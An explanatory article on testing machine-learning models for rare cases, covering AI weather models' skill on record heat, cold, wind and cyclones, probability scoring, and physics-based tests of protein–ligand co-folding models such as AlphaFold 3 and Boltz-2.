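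GraphCast does better than HRES on heat by one standard and worse by the other, but HRES does better on wind by both. Pangu-Weather and FuXi show the same pattern, so the evidence against the deterministic machine-learning models is stronger for wind than for temperature.

Selection on outcomes affects the reference data too. A search for the most extreme values in ERA5 will tend to pick moments when ERA5 itself errs towards the extreme. HRES-fc0 will usually be milder at those moments, which gives HRES an easier target. Zhang and colleagues noticed that HRES-fc0 was slightly less intense on the heat and cold records they had found in ERA5, and thought selection might be the reason. They therefore repeated the comparison with records identified from HRES-fc0, and also checked operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against it. HRES still performed best, though all the models were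 now scored against HRES's own starting states.

### Scores for probabilities

A forecaster who knows the odds in the example should state them, and a test should reward that. Suppose a forecast gives a record the probability p, and let o be 1 if the record falls and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is

(p − o)²,

averaged over all days, and lower is better. If the true chance of a record is q, the expected score is

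q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Only (p − q)² depends on the forecast, and it is zero when p equals q. The forecaster therefore does best by stating the true chance. Statisticians call such a score proper.

The Brier score takes no account of how far the temperature passes the record. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, covers the whole range of temperatures. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower, and let y be the temperature that occurs. Then

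CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z, and 0 otherwise. This amounts to computing a Brier score for every possible threshold z and adding them up along the temperature scale. For a forecast of a single value, the CRPS is simply the size of the error.

To concentrate on extremes, the threshold-weighted CRPS adds up only the part above a chosen threshold t:

twCRPS = ∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

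Ordinary days still affect the score through false alarms. If the temperature stays below t, any probability that the forecast put above t makes the score worse.

The table shows these scores for the example, with t set at the old record of 40 °C. The squared errors in the first row are calculated from the forecast's mean.

| Forecast | Squared error, record days only | Squared error, all days | Brier score | CRPS | twCRPS |
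|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of 42, 80% chance of 36 | 23.04 | 5.76 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Always 37.2 | 23.04 | 5.76 | 0.20 | 1.92 | 0.40 |
| 42 or 36, picked at random with those odds | 28.80 | 11.52 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 0.64 |
| Always 42 | 0 | 28.80 | 0.80 | 4.80 | 1.60 |

The true probabilities get the best result on all three proper scores, and "always 42" gets the worst. In practice, the probabilities come from an ensemble of forecasts, called members. If 10 of 50 members exceed the record, p is 20%.

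### Converting single forecasts into probabilities

Researchers can apply these scores to deterministic models if they first turn each single forecast into probabilities. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) compares GraphCast's rain forecasts with those of a high-resolution physics-based model in this way, treating the values at neighbouring grid points as an ensemble.

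*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) converts each forecast temperature into probabilities, using what happened after similar forecasts. If a model forecast 37.2 °C on ten days and two of them reached 42 °C, a forecast of 37.2 °C becomes a 20% chance of reaching 42 °C. The method finds the probabilities that give the lowest average continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), while requiring that a higher forecast never mean a lower chance of exceeding any given temperature. A model is therefore not penalized for forecasting extremes too mildly, as long as its higher forecasts tend to be followed by higher temperatures.

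They applied the method to GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES for 2020, with ERA5 as the reference for all four. GraphCast had a better threshold-weighted score than HRES for every kind of record and lead time they considered, across pressure, temperature, wind and rain. Its forecasts therefore contained more information about records than those of HRES, even though the values it predicted were not extreme enough.

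This measures a model's potential, because Biegert and colleagues fitted the probabilities to the same year that they tested. When they instead fitted them to 2018 and 2019 and applied them to 2020, the model rankings stayed largely the same for ordinary extremes. But the method, like a simple count of past hot days, gives any new record a probability of zero. Every model therefore got the same score on records, and a forecaster in 2020 could not have used the method to predict one.

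Biegert and colleagues also summarise a parallel study of 2022, co-authored by Zhang, in which all the models used the same starting data and the same reference. Scoring only the record days favoured HRES. With the converted forecasts, HRES was best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead. The AI models lost points mostly through missed records, and HRES mostly through false alarms. The difference in rankings came mainly from calibration, or how well the forecast values matched the actual odds of a record, and much less from how well the models distinguished record days from other days. Researchers on both sides of the dispute have therefore published much the same explanation.

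### Record heat in 2022

AI ensembles give probabilities directly. Zhang and colleagues expected such models to have similar trouble with record-breaking events, because the models learn from the same historical data. In slides from May 2026, they described their evaluation of these models as ongoing.

Wessel and colleagues tested two machine-learning models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of Google DeepMind's GenCast), on land temperatures from 2022. They compared them with ECMWF's physics-based IFS ensemble of 50 forecasts, using HRES-fc0 as the reference. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour, so an exceptionally warm night could qualify.

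In forecasts made three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% lower than that of the IFS ensemble, and WeatherGen's was 21% lower. For temperatures in the top tenth of the historical range, the improvements were 23% and 16%. The AI models' advantage was at least as large for records as for ordinary hot weather.

Wessel and colleagues also counted how often a record was hotter than every member of an ensemble. Depending on the lead time, this happened for 39–45% of records with the IFS ensemble, 9–17% with WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% with WeatherGen. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than any of the 50 IFS members had forecast only 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred. In Brussels, the AI models at first forecast too much heat, but their forecasts closer to the day corrected this.

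Weather services usually correct ensemble output statistically before issuing it. Wessel and colleagues tried a common correction called ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which replaces the ensemble with a bell curve whose centre and width depend on the ensemble's mean and spread. They fitted the formula for each grid cell to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. EMOS corrects consistent local biases and widens an ensemble whose members are too similar. The share of records beyond the whole ensemble fell to 9–16%, about as low as for the AI models, but the Brier score for records improved by only 14%, much less than for the AI models.

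The miss rate is calculated only from record days, so an ensemble can lower it by spreading its members too widely. Wessel and colleagues had to check the corrected forecasts' probabilities for extremes to find out whether this had happened.

### Tail calibration

A forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. A forecast can be calibrated on average but not for extreme events. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) introduces a stricter notion of calibration for events beyond a threshold. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) separates tail calibration into two conditions, one on how often extremes occur and one on how severe they are when they do.

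The condition on occurrence is

P(Y > t) = E[1 − F(t)].

On the left is how often the outcome Y passes the threshold, and on the right is the average probability that the forecasts gave to this. The condition on severity concerns only the cases in which Y does pass t. For those, one calculates

Fₜ(Y) = (F(Y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

which is the position of the outcome within the part of the forecast above t. The results should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a third of them were above 0.9, for example, the forecasts would be making extreme events too mild.

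Wessel and colleagues divided the number of records that occurred by the number expected from the forecast probabilities. A ratio of 1 is ideal. It was 1.48 for the IFS ensemble, which gave records too little probability, and 0.72 for the EMOS version, which gave them too much. WeatherNext 2 had a ratio of 0.97 and WeatherGen about 0.95. Both AI models also nearly met the condition on severity. EMOS had detected more records partly by overstating their probability everywhere, perhaps because a bell curve makes extreme temperatures too likely.

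### How far the heat result reaches

The choice of reference data also matters. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 cases of record heat by Wessel and colleagues' definition, and HRES-fc0 contains 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. With ERA5 as the reference, the IFS ensemble had a better Brier score than the AI models for records three days ahead, when it was night over most land. Half a day later, when most land was in daylight, the AI models scored better.

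Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the IFS ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours, and WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better. This is good support for the AI models' lead. But 50–52% of station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the IFS ensemble. Forecasts for a whole grid cell evidently often underestimate the most extreme heat at a single point inside it.

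The study covers one variable in one year, and ECMWF has since increased the resolution of its ensemble. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the WeatherNext 2 forecasts for 2022 came from a version trained on data through 2021. Some of the "record" temperatures, defined as those above the 1979–2017 maximum, may therefore have had a local precedent in its training data.

Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this by counting records from 1979 to 2021. They compared four AI ensembles with the IFS ensemble on a coarser grid, using ERA5 as the reference, and included cold and wind records. Two days ahead, all four AI ensembles had threshold-weighted scores for heat records that were 18% to 34% better than the IFS ensemble's. WeatherNext 2 stayed ahead at every lead time they tested. Their heat records were the highest values at either midnight or midday UTC, so most were probably daytime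 records. Wessel and colleagues also found the AI models ahead on daytime records when measured against ERA5.

They then raised the threshold beyond the old record in steps of the local standard deviation, a measure of how much each month's highest temperature varies from year to year. At two standard deviations beyond the record, the AI models' advantage on heat had grown to between 55% and 62%. The IFS ensemble had given such heat about eight times as much probability as its frequency warranted, and most of the AI models' gain came from fewer false alarms, so the larger advantage doesn't show that they get better as the heat gets more extreme. When the extreme heat occurred, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than that of the IFS ensemble. However, that comparison selects cases by their outcome, which favours an ensemble that exaggerates the chance of such heat, and it rests on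 just 28 cases.

Part of the AI models' advantage may come from the threshold, because the records came from ERA5, whose climate differs slightly from that of the model behind the IFS ensemble. When Van Velthoven and colleagues used HRES-fc0 as the reference, three of the four AI models generally lost their lead on heat just above the record, though most regained it at higher thresholds.

The evidence is better for cold. In the 203 cases at two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted score was 0.38, against 0.74 for the IFS ensemble. Results for wind were mixed. Ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score at the same distance beyond the record was 21% worse than that of the IFS ensemble, and a small version of GenCast was worse on wind records throughout.

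So Zhang and colleagues' warning still applies to single-valued AI forecasts, most clearly for wind. Their expectation that AI ensembles would also trail physics-based models was wrong for heat in 2022. That result doesn't show that AI ensembles can extrapolate without limit, because they only had to beat the IFS ensemble, and a local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in the model's training data, as the Dubai storm did.

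### 178 cyclones

Temperature is convenient for this kind of test because it varies smoothly and provides many cases. Tropical cyclones are much rarer. Chalumeau and colleagues collected 178 cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025, and examined 15-day forecasts from ensembles of about 50 members.

Earlier studies often measured the error of the ensemble's average storm position. This can mislead when the members split into separate clusters, as the IFS ensemble did for Typhoon Bualoi in 2025, because the average may fall where no member puts the storm. Chalumeau and colleagues therefore turned the members' positions into a smooth map of probability density and scored the forecast by the negative logarithm of the density at the storm's true position. A lower score means the forecast had put more probability there.

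GenCast scored better than the IFS ensemble on 68% of the 106 storms with enough data in 2021–2023, while FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, did so on about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. FGN also located the strongest winds and lowest pressures better. For much of the forecast, both AI models tended to underestimate peak winds, whereas the IFS ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. The AI models did reproduce the link between a storm's strongest wind and its lowest pressure, with rank correlations of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in HRES-fc0.

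All 178 were real storms that reached hurricane strength, so this too is a test on selected outcomes. A model would not lose points for predicting many cyclones that never formed. The position score also leaves out any ensemble member in which the storm is missing. Chalumeau and colleagues report separately how often the members contained the storm, which in 2025 was 79% for FGN and 66% for the IFS ensemble. They note that a proper check of the forecast chance of a cyclone would have to include periods without one.

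### How many cases are enough

Forty-one storms is a small sample. If FGN won on 37 of them, and the storms were independent, a 95% confidence interval for its true win rate runs from about 77% to 97%, which is clearly better than even. FGN also beat GenCast on 25 of the 41 storms (61%), but two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

Failures that have never occurred in testing are harder to rule out. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of some kind of case. The chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance is 5%:

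(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

A model with no failures in 300 trials could still be failing on about 1% of cases. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. With only 28 trials, the number of cases of the deepest heat records in 2022, a perfect result would be compatible with a failure rate of 10%.

The trials also have to be independent, which weather records are not. One heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring grid cells for several days, and a model that misses it in one cell will probably miss it in the next. If 300 trials came from 30 heatwaves, and the model always got all ten cells in a heatwave right or all ten wrong, there would be only 30 independent trials. The limit on the failure rate would then be about 10%, not 1%.

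Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison using only the largest record for each grid cell and month, which removes much of the repetition in time but not between neighbouring cells. Wessel and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by resampling blocks of five consecutive days to keep spells of weather intact. Their interval for WeatherNext 2's 24% improvement on records ran from 23% to 26%. This interval covers only the variation from a different mix of days in 2022, so the improvement in a year with different heatwaves could fall outside it.

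Data on rare extremes accumulate slowly. In the 2020 data that Van Velthoven and colleagues used, about one land case in 600 was a heat record. Only 62 cases in the whole year, or about one in 75,000, broke the record by more than two standard deviations, and many of those probably came from the same few heatwaves.

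## Test cases built from known laws and from new experiments

Researchers can test a model without waiting for rare cases to accumulate. They can build an input whose correct output follows from theory, or check that a change to the input changes the output as it should. They can also search for inputs that lead to extreme outcomes, or make new measurements after a model has finished training.

### Destroying a binding site

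ATP, which carries energy in cells, has a negatively charged tail. In the human protein CDK2, positively charged amino acids help hold it in place, so replacing them should weaken or prevent binding. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, used cases like this to test AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

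They took the 11 amino acids in CDK2 whose side chains came within 3.5 ångströms of ATP and replaced them all in three different ways. Glycine has almost no side chain, so changing everything to glycine removes most of the contacts. Phenylalanine is bulky and repels water, so it fills the pocket. In the third version, each amino acid became a very different one, as measured by the Miyata distance,

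d = √[(Δp/σₚ)² + (Δv/σᵥ)²].

Here Δp and Δv are the differences in polarity and volume between two amino acids, and σₚ and σᵥ are the standard deviations of those differences. Lysine, which is large and positively charged, became glycine, which is at a distance of 3.54 from it.

With the real protein, AlphaFold 3 placed ATP 0.2 ångströms from its measured position, and the least accurate model, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, was 2.2 ångströms off. When the pocket's amino acids were replaced with glycine, all four models left ATP in much the same place. Phenylalanine had more effect, but RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 still put ATP entirely inside a pocket that should have been full. The models also kept ATP in the pocket when the amino acids were replaced with dissimilar ones. Several predictions for the phenylalanine and dissimilar versions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.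 Boltz-1 and Chai-1 adapted somewhat, stacking one of ATP's rings against a newly introduced tryptophan, which is a favourable contact.

All four models had CDK2 with ATP in their training data, so they might have recalled it. Masters and colleagues repeated the test on another protein, MEK1, with an inhibitor that none of the models had in training. Three models predicted the pose correctly for the unmodified protein and gave nearly the same pose after every change. RoseTTAFold All-Atom got the pose wrong even for the unmodified protein. The three models can't have recalled this exact complex, but they could have recalled a related one, since the MEK1 complex scores 46 out of 100 for similarity to the training data on the Runs N' Poses scale.

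In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee, Carlos Outeiral, objected that a couple of case studies could not support such a general conclusion. Masters and colleagues responded by running AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes from a standard benchmark, with the same three kinds of change. For each kind of change, more than half of the poses that had been correct for the real protein stayed the same.

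Even high-confidence predictions often failed this test. AlphaFold 3 gives each ligand a confidence score from 0 to 100. Among complexes scoring above 80, 78% of poses were correct for the real protein, and 42% to 52% were still in the original position after the pocket was destroyed. Another referee wanted the analysis limited to scores above 90, because lower scores already mark a structure as unreliable. Masters and colleagues replied that fewer than 5% of the 285 ligands scored that high on average, so this limit would exclude nearly every prediction that people use.

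### Changing the ligand instead

Masters and colleagues also altered the ligand while keeping the protein unchanged. They added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which removes its hydrogen bonds and makes it bulkier. They also replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with groups carrying one, two or three positive charges.

To check what should happen, they simulated the motion of the atoms using physical forces. A ligand may take far too long to leave its pocket in an ordinary simulation, so they used funnel metadynamics, which adds an artificial push to make the ligand leave and return many times. They then corrected for the push to calculate the probability that the ligand is bound.

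| Case | Simulated chance of being bound | Co-folding predictions |
|---|---|---|
| CDK2 and ATP, unmodified | 0.61 | Bound in all four models |
| Pocket changed to glycine | 0.42 | Nearly unchanged |
| Pocket changed to phenylalanine | 0.00 | Some movement, still biased towards the pocket |
| Pocket changed to dissimilar amino acids | 0.00 | Still in the pocket |
| Glucose, unmodified | 0.91 | In the right pocket in all four models |
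| Glucose with one methyl group | 0.81 | Chai-1 moved it out, the others barely moved it |
| Glucose with two methyl groups | 0.06 | AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom began to move it out |
| ATP with three positive charges | 0.00 | AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out |

The models partly adapted to the altered ligands. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved glucose further out with each methyl group, while Boltz-1 kept even the fully methylated version close to the original site. Masters and colleagues credit Chai-1 with responding as expected to the first methyl group. But in their own simulation, glucose with one methyl group is still bound 81% of the time, so the three models that left it in place were probably right.

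### Does an unchanged pose mean that a model has learned no physics?

Masters and colleagues conclude that the models place ligands according to patterns in the overall protein sequence rather than physical interactions. This conclusion follows from the unchanged poses only if several assumptions hold.

The test assumes that a model can predict that a ligand does not bind, but a co-folding model always outputs a position for every atom. It can place the ligand elsewhere on the protein's surface but cannot leave it floating free. If the ligand has to go somewhere, the old pocket might be the best place left, even according to a perfect model of the forces. This would not explain overlapping atoms.

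The models also did not learn from training when binding fails. The Protein Data Bank contains complexes that formed, so the models learn which pose is likely given that the ligand binds. The mutation test concerns the probability that the ligand binds at all, and a model could predict the poses of bound ligands perfectly without any information about that probability. One referee found the results "perhaps unsurprising" because the models were designed for pairs known to interact.

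The mutations may also have changed less of the input than they seem to. Most co-folding models receive an alignment of related sequences and the structures of similar proteins, in addition to the protein's own sequence. A search with the mutated sequence probably returns the same related proteins, so much of the input still describes the original protein. Masters and colleagues accept this as a likely cause, but add that it can't be the whole explanation because Chai-1 made the same kind of error without using alignments.

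It is also uncertain whether the altered proteins would fold. Nobody has made them or measured what they bind. If a mutant did not fold, there would be no pocket and no correct pose to predict. When a referee raised this, Masters and colleagues had AlphaFold 3 predict the 285 sets of mutants without their ligands, and in 95% of cases the predicted structure stayed within 1.5 ångströms of the original. But this check works only if AlphaFold 3 can predict the effects of mutations, and that ability is in doubt.

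Mutants that fold may still bind ATP. In the simulations, ATP kept several contacts with the backbone of the glycine version of CDK2, so it was still bound 42% of the time, compared with 61% for the real protein. Predicting an unchanged pose for the glycine version is therefore reasonable, and is only weak evidence against the models.

Finally, the inference assumes that a physics-based method would pass. In response to the referees, Masters and colleagues tried two quick physics-based methods. One estimates binding energy from a force field, a formula that gives the energy of any arrangement of atoms. It rated ATP binding as stronger in the pocket filled with phenylalanine than in the real one, at −236 against −194 kilojoules per mole. The other, a docking program, placed ATP about as close to its original position in the altered pocket as in the real one. Both methods started from structures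 that a co-folding model had built with the ligand in place, which made binding look easier, but approximate physics can evidently fail this test too.

There is good support for a narrower conclusion, that the predicted pose depends much less on the pocket's side chains than real binding does. The best evidence comes from the phenylalanine and dissimilar versions, where the simulations found no binding and some predictions contained overlapping atoms. The models may still have learned some physics, and many of the poses did move.

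Real ligands that bind in unusual places avoid most of these objections, because their true positions have been measured. Some drugs bind at an allosteric site, a pocket away from the protein's main one. *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go* reports that Boltz-1 found the right pose for most ligands of main pockets but missed by more than 10 ångströms for most allosteric ones. Nittinger and colleagues, whose work it discusses, found that co-folding models often put allosteric ligands in the main pocket. They improved the results modestly by supplying two copies of the ligand, hoping that one would block the main pocket and force the other into the allosteric one.

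### Looking at the structures a model rarely produces

A single predicted pose is limited evidence of what a co-folding model has learned, because the model defines probabilities for many structures. It starts from random noise and adds fresh noise at each step, so repeated runs give different results. A structure with probability p takes about 1/p runs to appear, so rare structures take many runs to find.

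Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, reached them in Boltz-2 with transition path sampling, a method from molecular simulation. It takes a finished run, keeps everything up to a randomly chosen step and alters the noise from there on:

ξ′ = ρξ + √(1 − ρ²) z.

Here ξ is the old noise, z is new random noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the new run resembles the old one. The weights keep the noise at its normal strength, so the new run is one that Boltz-2 could have produced by itself. To encourage variety, the method gives each structure a penalty V that is higher for kinds of structure that have already appeared often. It accepts the new run with probability

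min(1, e^(V − V′)),

where V′ is the penalty for the new structure. Correcting for the penalties at the end recovers Boltz-2's own probabilities.

Some of the results suggest that Boltz-2 has learned real physics. EF-Tu, a protein that bacteria use to build other proteins, has a compact form and an open form. Boltz-2 connects the two through a half-open form unlike anything in its training data. One force field has an energy minimum at exactly this form, as one would expect if it were a real intermediate. A second force field has no minimum there, so the support is partial.

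In another test, a molecule called 4-FPP could bind to either of two pockets in the protein p38α. Boltz-2 put it in the main pocket 99.97% of the time. When Hasyim added a second molecule that occupies the main pocket, Boltz-2 put 4-FPP in the other pocket 99.99% of the time. Both placements match crystal structures, but the training data contained similar structures. The path 4-FPP takes out of the second pocket provides better evidence. Along that path, the energy barrier from the force field has much the same shape as the barrier implied by Boltz-2's probabilities.

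Other results indicate that memorisation can determine Boltz-2's answer for some complexes but play little part in others. For 8C3U, a complex from Runs N' Poses, Boltz-2 never produced the correct pose. It produced three kinds of pose, all 20 to 28 ångströms from the correct one and far more similar to training ligands than the correct one was. For another complex, 8CJG, it produced the correct pose 74% of the time, even though that pose had little similarity to the training data.

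The probabilities Boltz-2 assigned to protein structures were wrong in nearly every case. Chignolin, a tiny protein, is unfolded about 45% of the time in experiments, but Boltz-2 gave it a 0.0025% chance of leaving the folded state. Hasyim concludes that Boltz-2 has learned physically plausible shapes with the wrong statistical weights. The study covers only a handful of proteins, and the force fields used to judge the rare structures are approximations. Still, it explains how a model could respond too weakly to a mutation, since the model may be able to produce the right structure but give it almost no probability.

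These failures may be partly due to how the networks are built. *Boltz-1 as a force field*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether Boltz-1's architecture can learn the energy of different arrangements of atoms. It did poorly. To learn energies accurately, a network must receive the distances between atoms in a suitable form when it calculates how strongly the components in each pair influence each other. Boltz-1 doesn't construct its distance features suitably, and simple design changes improved its energies significantly. More training data alone may therefore not be enough. However, learning energies is a different task from predicting poses, so improving one may not improve the other.

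### Metamorphic testing

Nobody may know the right output for a new input, but it is sometimes clear how the output should change when the input does. Metamorphic testing uses this. If f is the model, T is a change to the input and S is the change that should result in the output, the test checks whether

f(T(x)) = S(f(x)).

Software engineers developed the method for programs whose correct output is unknown or impractical to compute. In *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to neural networks that predict how a fluid flows past a cylinder. The networks represent the fluid as a mesh of points, each with a position and a velocity.

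The physical laws here stay the same when left and right are swapped, so the mirror image of a flow should develop into the mirror image of the original result. A model can be tested against this symmetry.

1. Run the network on a flow and record the predicted velocity at every point.
2. Reflect the starting flow. The velocity at position (x, y) moves to (x, −y), and its sideways component changes sign. Labels for the inlet, outlet and walls move in the same way.
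3. Run the network on the reflected flow.
4. Reflect the new prediction back and compare it with the original one.

If the first prediction is a velocity of (3, 0.5) at the point (2, 1), the second should be (3, −0.5) at the point (2, −1). Any difference beyond rounding error means that at least one prediction is wrong, and the test doesn't require knowing the true flow.

The relation holds only if the setup is symmetric. In the standard test data, the cylinder sits 7.2 mm off centre and many mesh points have no exact partner on the other side, so a reflected flow placed back on the same mesh no longer fits the obstacle. The main network failed on all ten moments tested, with a typical difference of 74% of the size of the flow, but Li and colleagues could not tell how much of that difference came from the mismatched mesh. They therefore built a perfectly symmetric mesh with no cylinder. All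 six trained versions of the network failed on it with each of three inputs, and the difference in the first test was 110%.

For comparison, the network's typical one-step error on ordinary test data was about 2%, so that test did not reveal the broken symmetry. The symmetric mesh was unlike anything in the training data, however, so the failure may matter little to someone who only uses the network on flows like the training flows.

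Conservation laws provide another kind of test. If a fluid can't be compressed, as much must flow into any small region as flows out. Li and colleagues wanted to check this, but their mesh was so coarse that the calculation showed an imbalance even for the reference flow. An imbalance in the network's prediction therefore wouldn't by itself mean the prediction was wrong. They could only confirm that the network's imbalance was within about 1% of the reference imbalance. They rejected the test for air flowing around a wing at high speed, because air can be compressed.

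Passing such a test is limited evidence too. A network that always predicted zero velocity would pass both the mirror test and the conservation test. The flow network also gave identical results when the researchers renumbered the mesh points, but only because its architecture guarantees this.

The experiments of Masters and colleagues fit the same scheme, with the looser relation that the ligand should leave if the pocket is destroyed. Li and colleagues accept a relation as an exact test only if it holds under the test conditions. By that standard, the phenylalanine version is a fair test if the protein still folds, but the glycine version is not, because the simulations show that ATP often stays.

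### Searching for extreme cases

Tests built by hand contain only the situations that someone thought of. A search can find others. The storm that Hakim and Agrawal made by altering the weather before Hurricane Fiona came from a search of this kind, which minimised

J = (h − g)² + a × (size of the change to the starting weather) + b × (size of the change in the first hour).

The first term compares the forecast height of a pressure surface, h, with a target height, g, at the place where Hurricane Sandy came ashore. A lower height means a deeper storm. The second term keeps the altered weather close to the real weather, and the third suppresses artificial noise. Hakim and Agrawal ran 1,000 rounds of small adjustments to the starting state.

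The search lowered the storm's central pressure from 976 to 919 hectopascals, compared with 940 for Sandy. None of 1,000 forecasts made with random changes of similar size produced a storm close to it in position and strength. Hakim and Agrawal also turned four other hurricanes into Sandy-like storms. Most of the effect came from changes to a trough in the jet stream, which then merged with the hurricane.

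The storm's severity depends partly on the value the user chooses for *a*. A value five times as large gives a storm about as deep as Sandy, and a value of zero gives one that deepens to 896 hectopascals. The search also doesn't estimate the storm's probability, and the storm would require a trough about as cold as any on record there for the time of year.

Another problem with testing a model this way is that the search can reach its target through errors in the model. The weather model, NeuralGCM, solves equations of motion and adds a learned correction, but its grid is too coarse to resolve a hurricane's core. Its ordinary forecast put Fiona's pressure at 976 to 990 hectopascals, when the real storm was at about 930 to 935. Two finer versions of NeuralGCM, with separately trained corrections, also produced the new storm, at 927 and 929 hectopascals, which makes an error peculiar to one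 network less likely. Starting a detailed physics-based model from the same altered weather would be a stronger check, but Hakim and Agrawal leave that for future work.

Rare-event sampling can estimate the probability of extreme events. Lancelin and colleagues used it to study heatwaves in PlaSim, a fairly simple physics-based climate model. They ran 400 simulations side by side. At set times, an AI emulator trained on 100 years of PlaSim data forecast which simulations were heading towards a heatwave. The method then copied those simulations and dropped some of the others. When it copies a simulation, it divides that simulation's weight among the copies, so one with a weight of 1/400 becomes two with weights of 1/800. This keeps the probability estimates unbiased even though heatwaves are heavily overrepresented in the sample.

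With 400 simulations, this method accurately estimated the frequency of heatwaves that occur once in 50,000 years. An ordinary set of 400 simulations was accurate only for heatwaves that occur about once in 50 years or more often. For a 10,000-year heatwave, the method needed up to 100 times less computation.

The AI emulator guided the search for heatwaves well but was a poor substitute for PlaSim. When Lancelin and colleagues ran the emulator alone, it gave wrong frequencies even for heatwaves that occur about once a decade. In the combined method, the emulator's errors can make the search less efficient, but PlaSim still simulates the heatwaves. The study does not address whether PlaSim's heatwaves are as frequent as real ones.

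The same distinction applies to searches within an AI model. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) steers an AI climate emulator towards extreme heat and drought in the Pacific Northwest. Without steering, only 2 of 16 sets of samples contained any examples of the most extreme temperature. The researchers checked their steered estimates against about ten million unsteered samples from the same emulator. This tests whether the method recovers the emulator's probabilities, but checking whether those probabilities are right requires climate data or another model.

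### New measurements

The most direct test is to measure something that the model could not have learned from. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* did this for Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. The researchers had unpublished structures of 551 ligands bound to Mac1 (an earlier version of the study counted 557), which they had measured during a search for antiviral drugs. They used AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 to predict these structures. For comparison, they ran the docking program DOCK3.7 on one known structure of the protein.

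Of the 551 structures, 489 were clear enough to judge the predictions against. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 ångströms of the measured position, compared with 53% for Boltz-2 and 40% for DOCK3.7. Accuracy was hardly related to how much a ligand resembled those in the training data, and AlphaFold 3 placed some very dissimilar ligands within 1 ångström.

The Mac1 ligands were new molecules in a familiar pocket, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Runs N' Poses, where success fell as similarity fell. Up to 326 of the group's earlier molecules were in public databases before the models' training cutoffs, and most of the new ligands belonged to four chemical families. Also, unlike Runs N' Poses, the Mac1 study measured similarity by the ligands' chemical structures alone. The Mac1 result is good evidence that co-folding works for new ligands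 of a well-studied protein, as in the later stages of a drug project, but it provides little evidence about unfamiliar pockets.

The models were much worse at predicting how the protein changes shape. In 20 structures, a loop of Mac1 had moved by about 8 ångströms to make room for the ligand, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these movements. It predicted 4 of 19 smaller twists in the backbone and another 8 that had not occurred. Yet it often placed the ligand correctly even when it had the protein wrong. The published reply to referees for *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* gives an interpretation it calls "a somewhat unsettling one": the models may rely on familiar contacts between ligand and protein without modelling the physics of the whole complex. Contacts with neighbouring molecules in the crystal may also have caused some of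 the movements, and the models had no information about those contacts.

The researchers had also measured how strongly 202 of the ligands inhibited Mac1. Boltz-2 predicts this strength directly, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.6 with the measurements. But its average error was about 1.6 kilocalories per mole, which is larger than the 0.93 that would result from predicting the average strength for every ligand. Boltz-2 was better at ranking the ligands than at predicting their strengths. After the researchers corrected its predictions with a straight line fitted to the measurements, the error fell to about 0.7. A chemist with a new target would need some measurements before making that correction.

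All of these ligands were known to bind. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* checked whether the models can recognise molecules that don't bind, using results from three earlier drug searches in which chemists had tested hundreds of molecules in the laboratory. The table gives the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen binder above a randomly chosen non-binder, which would be 50% if the method were guessing.

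| Target protein | Molecules tested | DOCK3.7 score | Boltz-2 predicted strength | AlphaFold 3 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ₂ receptor | 506 | 78.8% | 83.8% | 56.1% |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 1,293 | 76.5% | 68.1% | 60.5% |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 541 | about 71% | about 71% | 46.4% |

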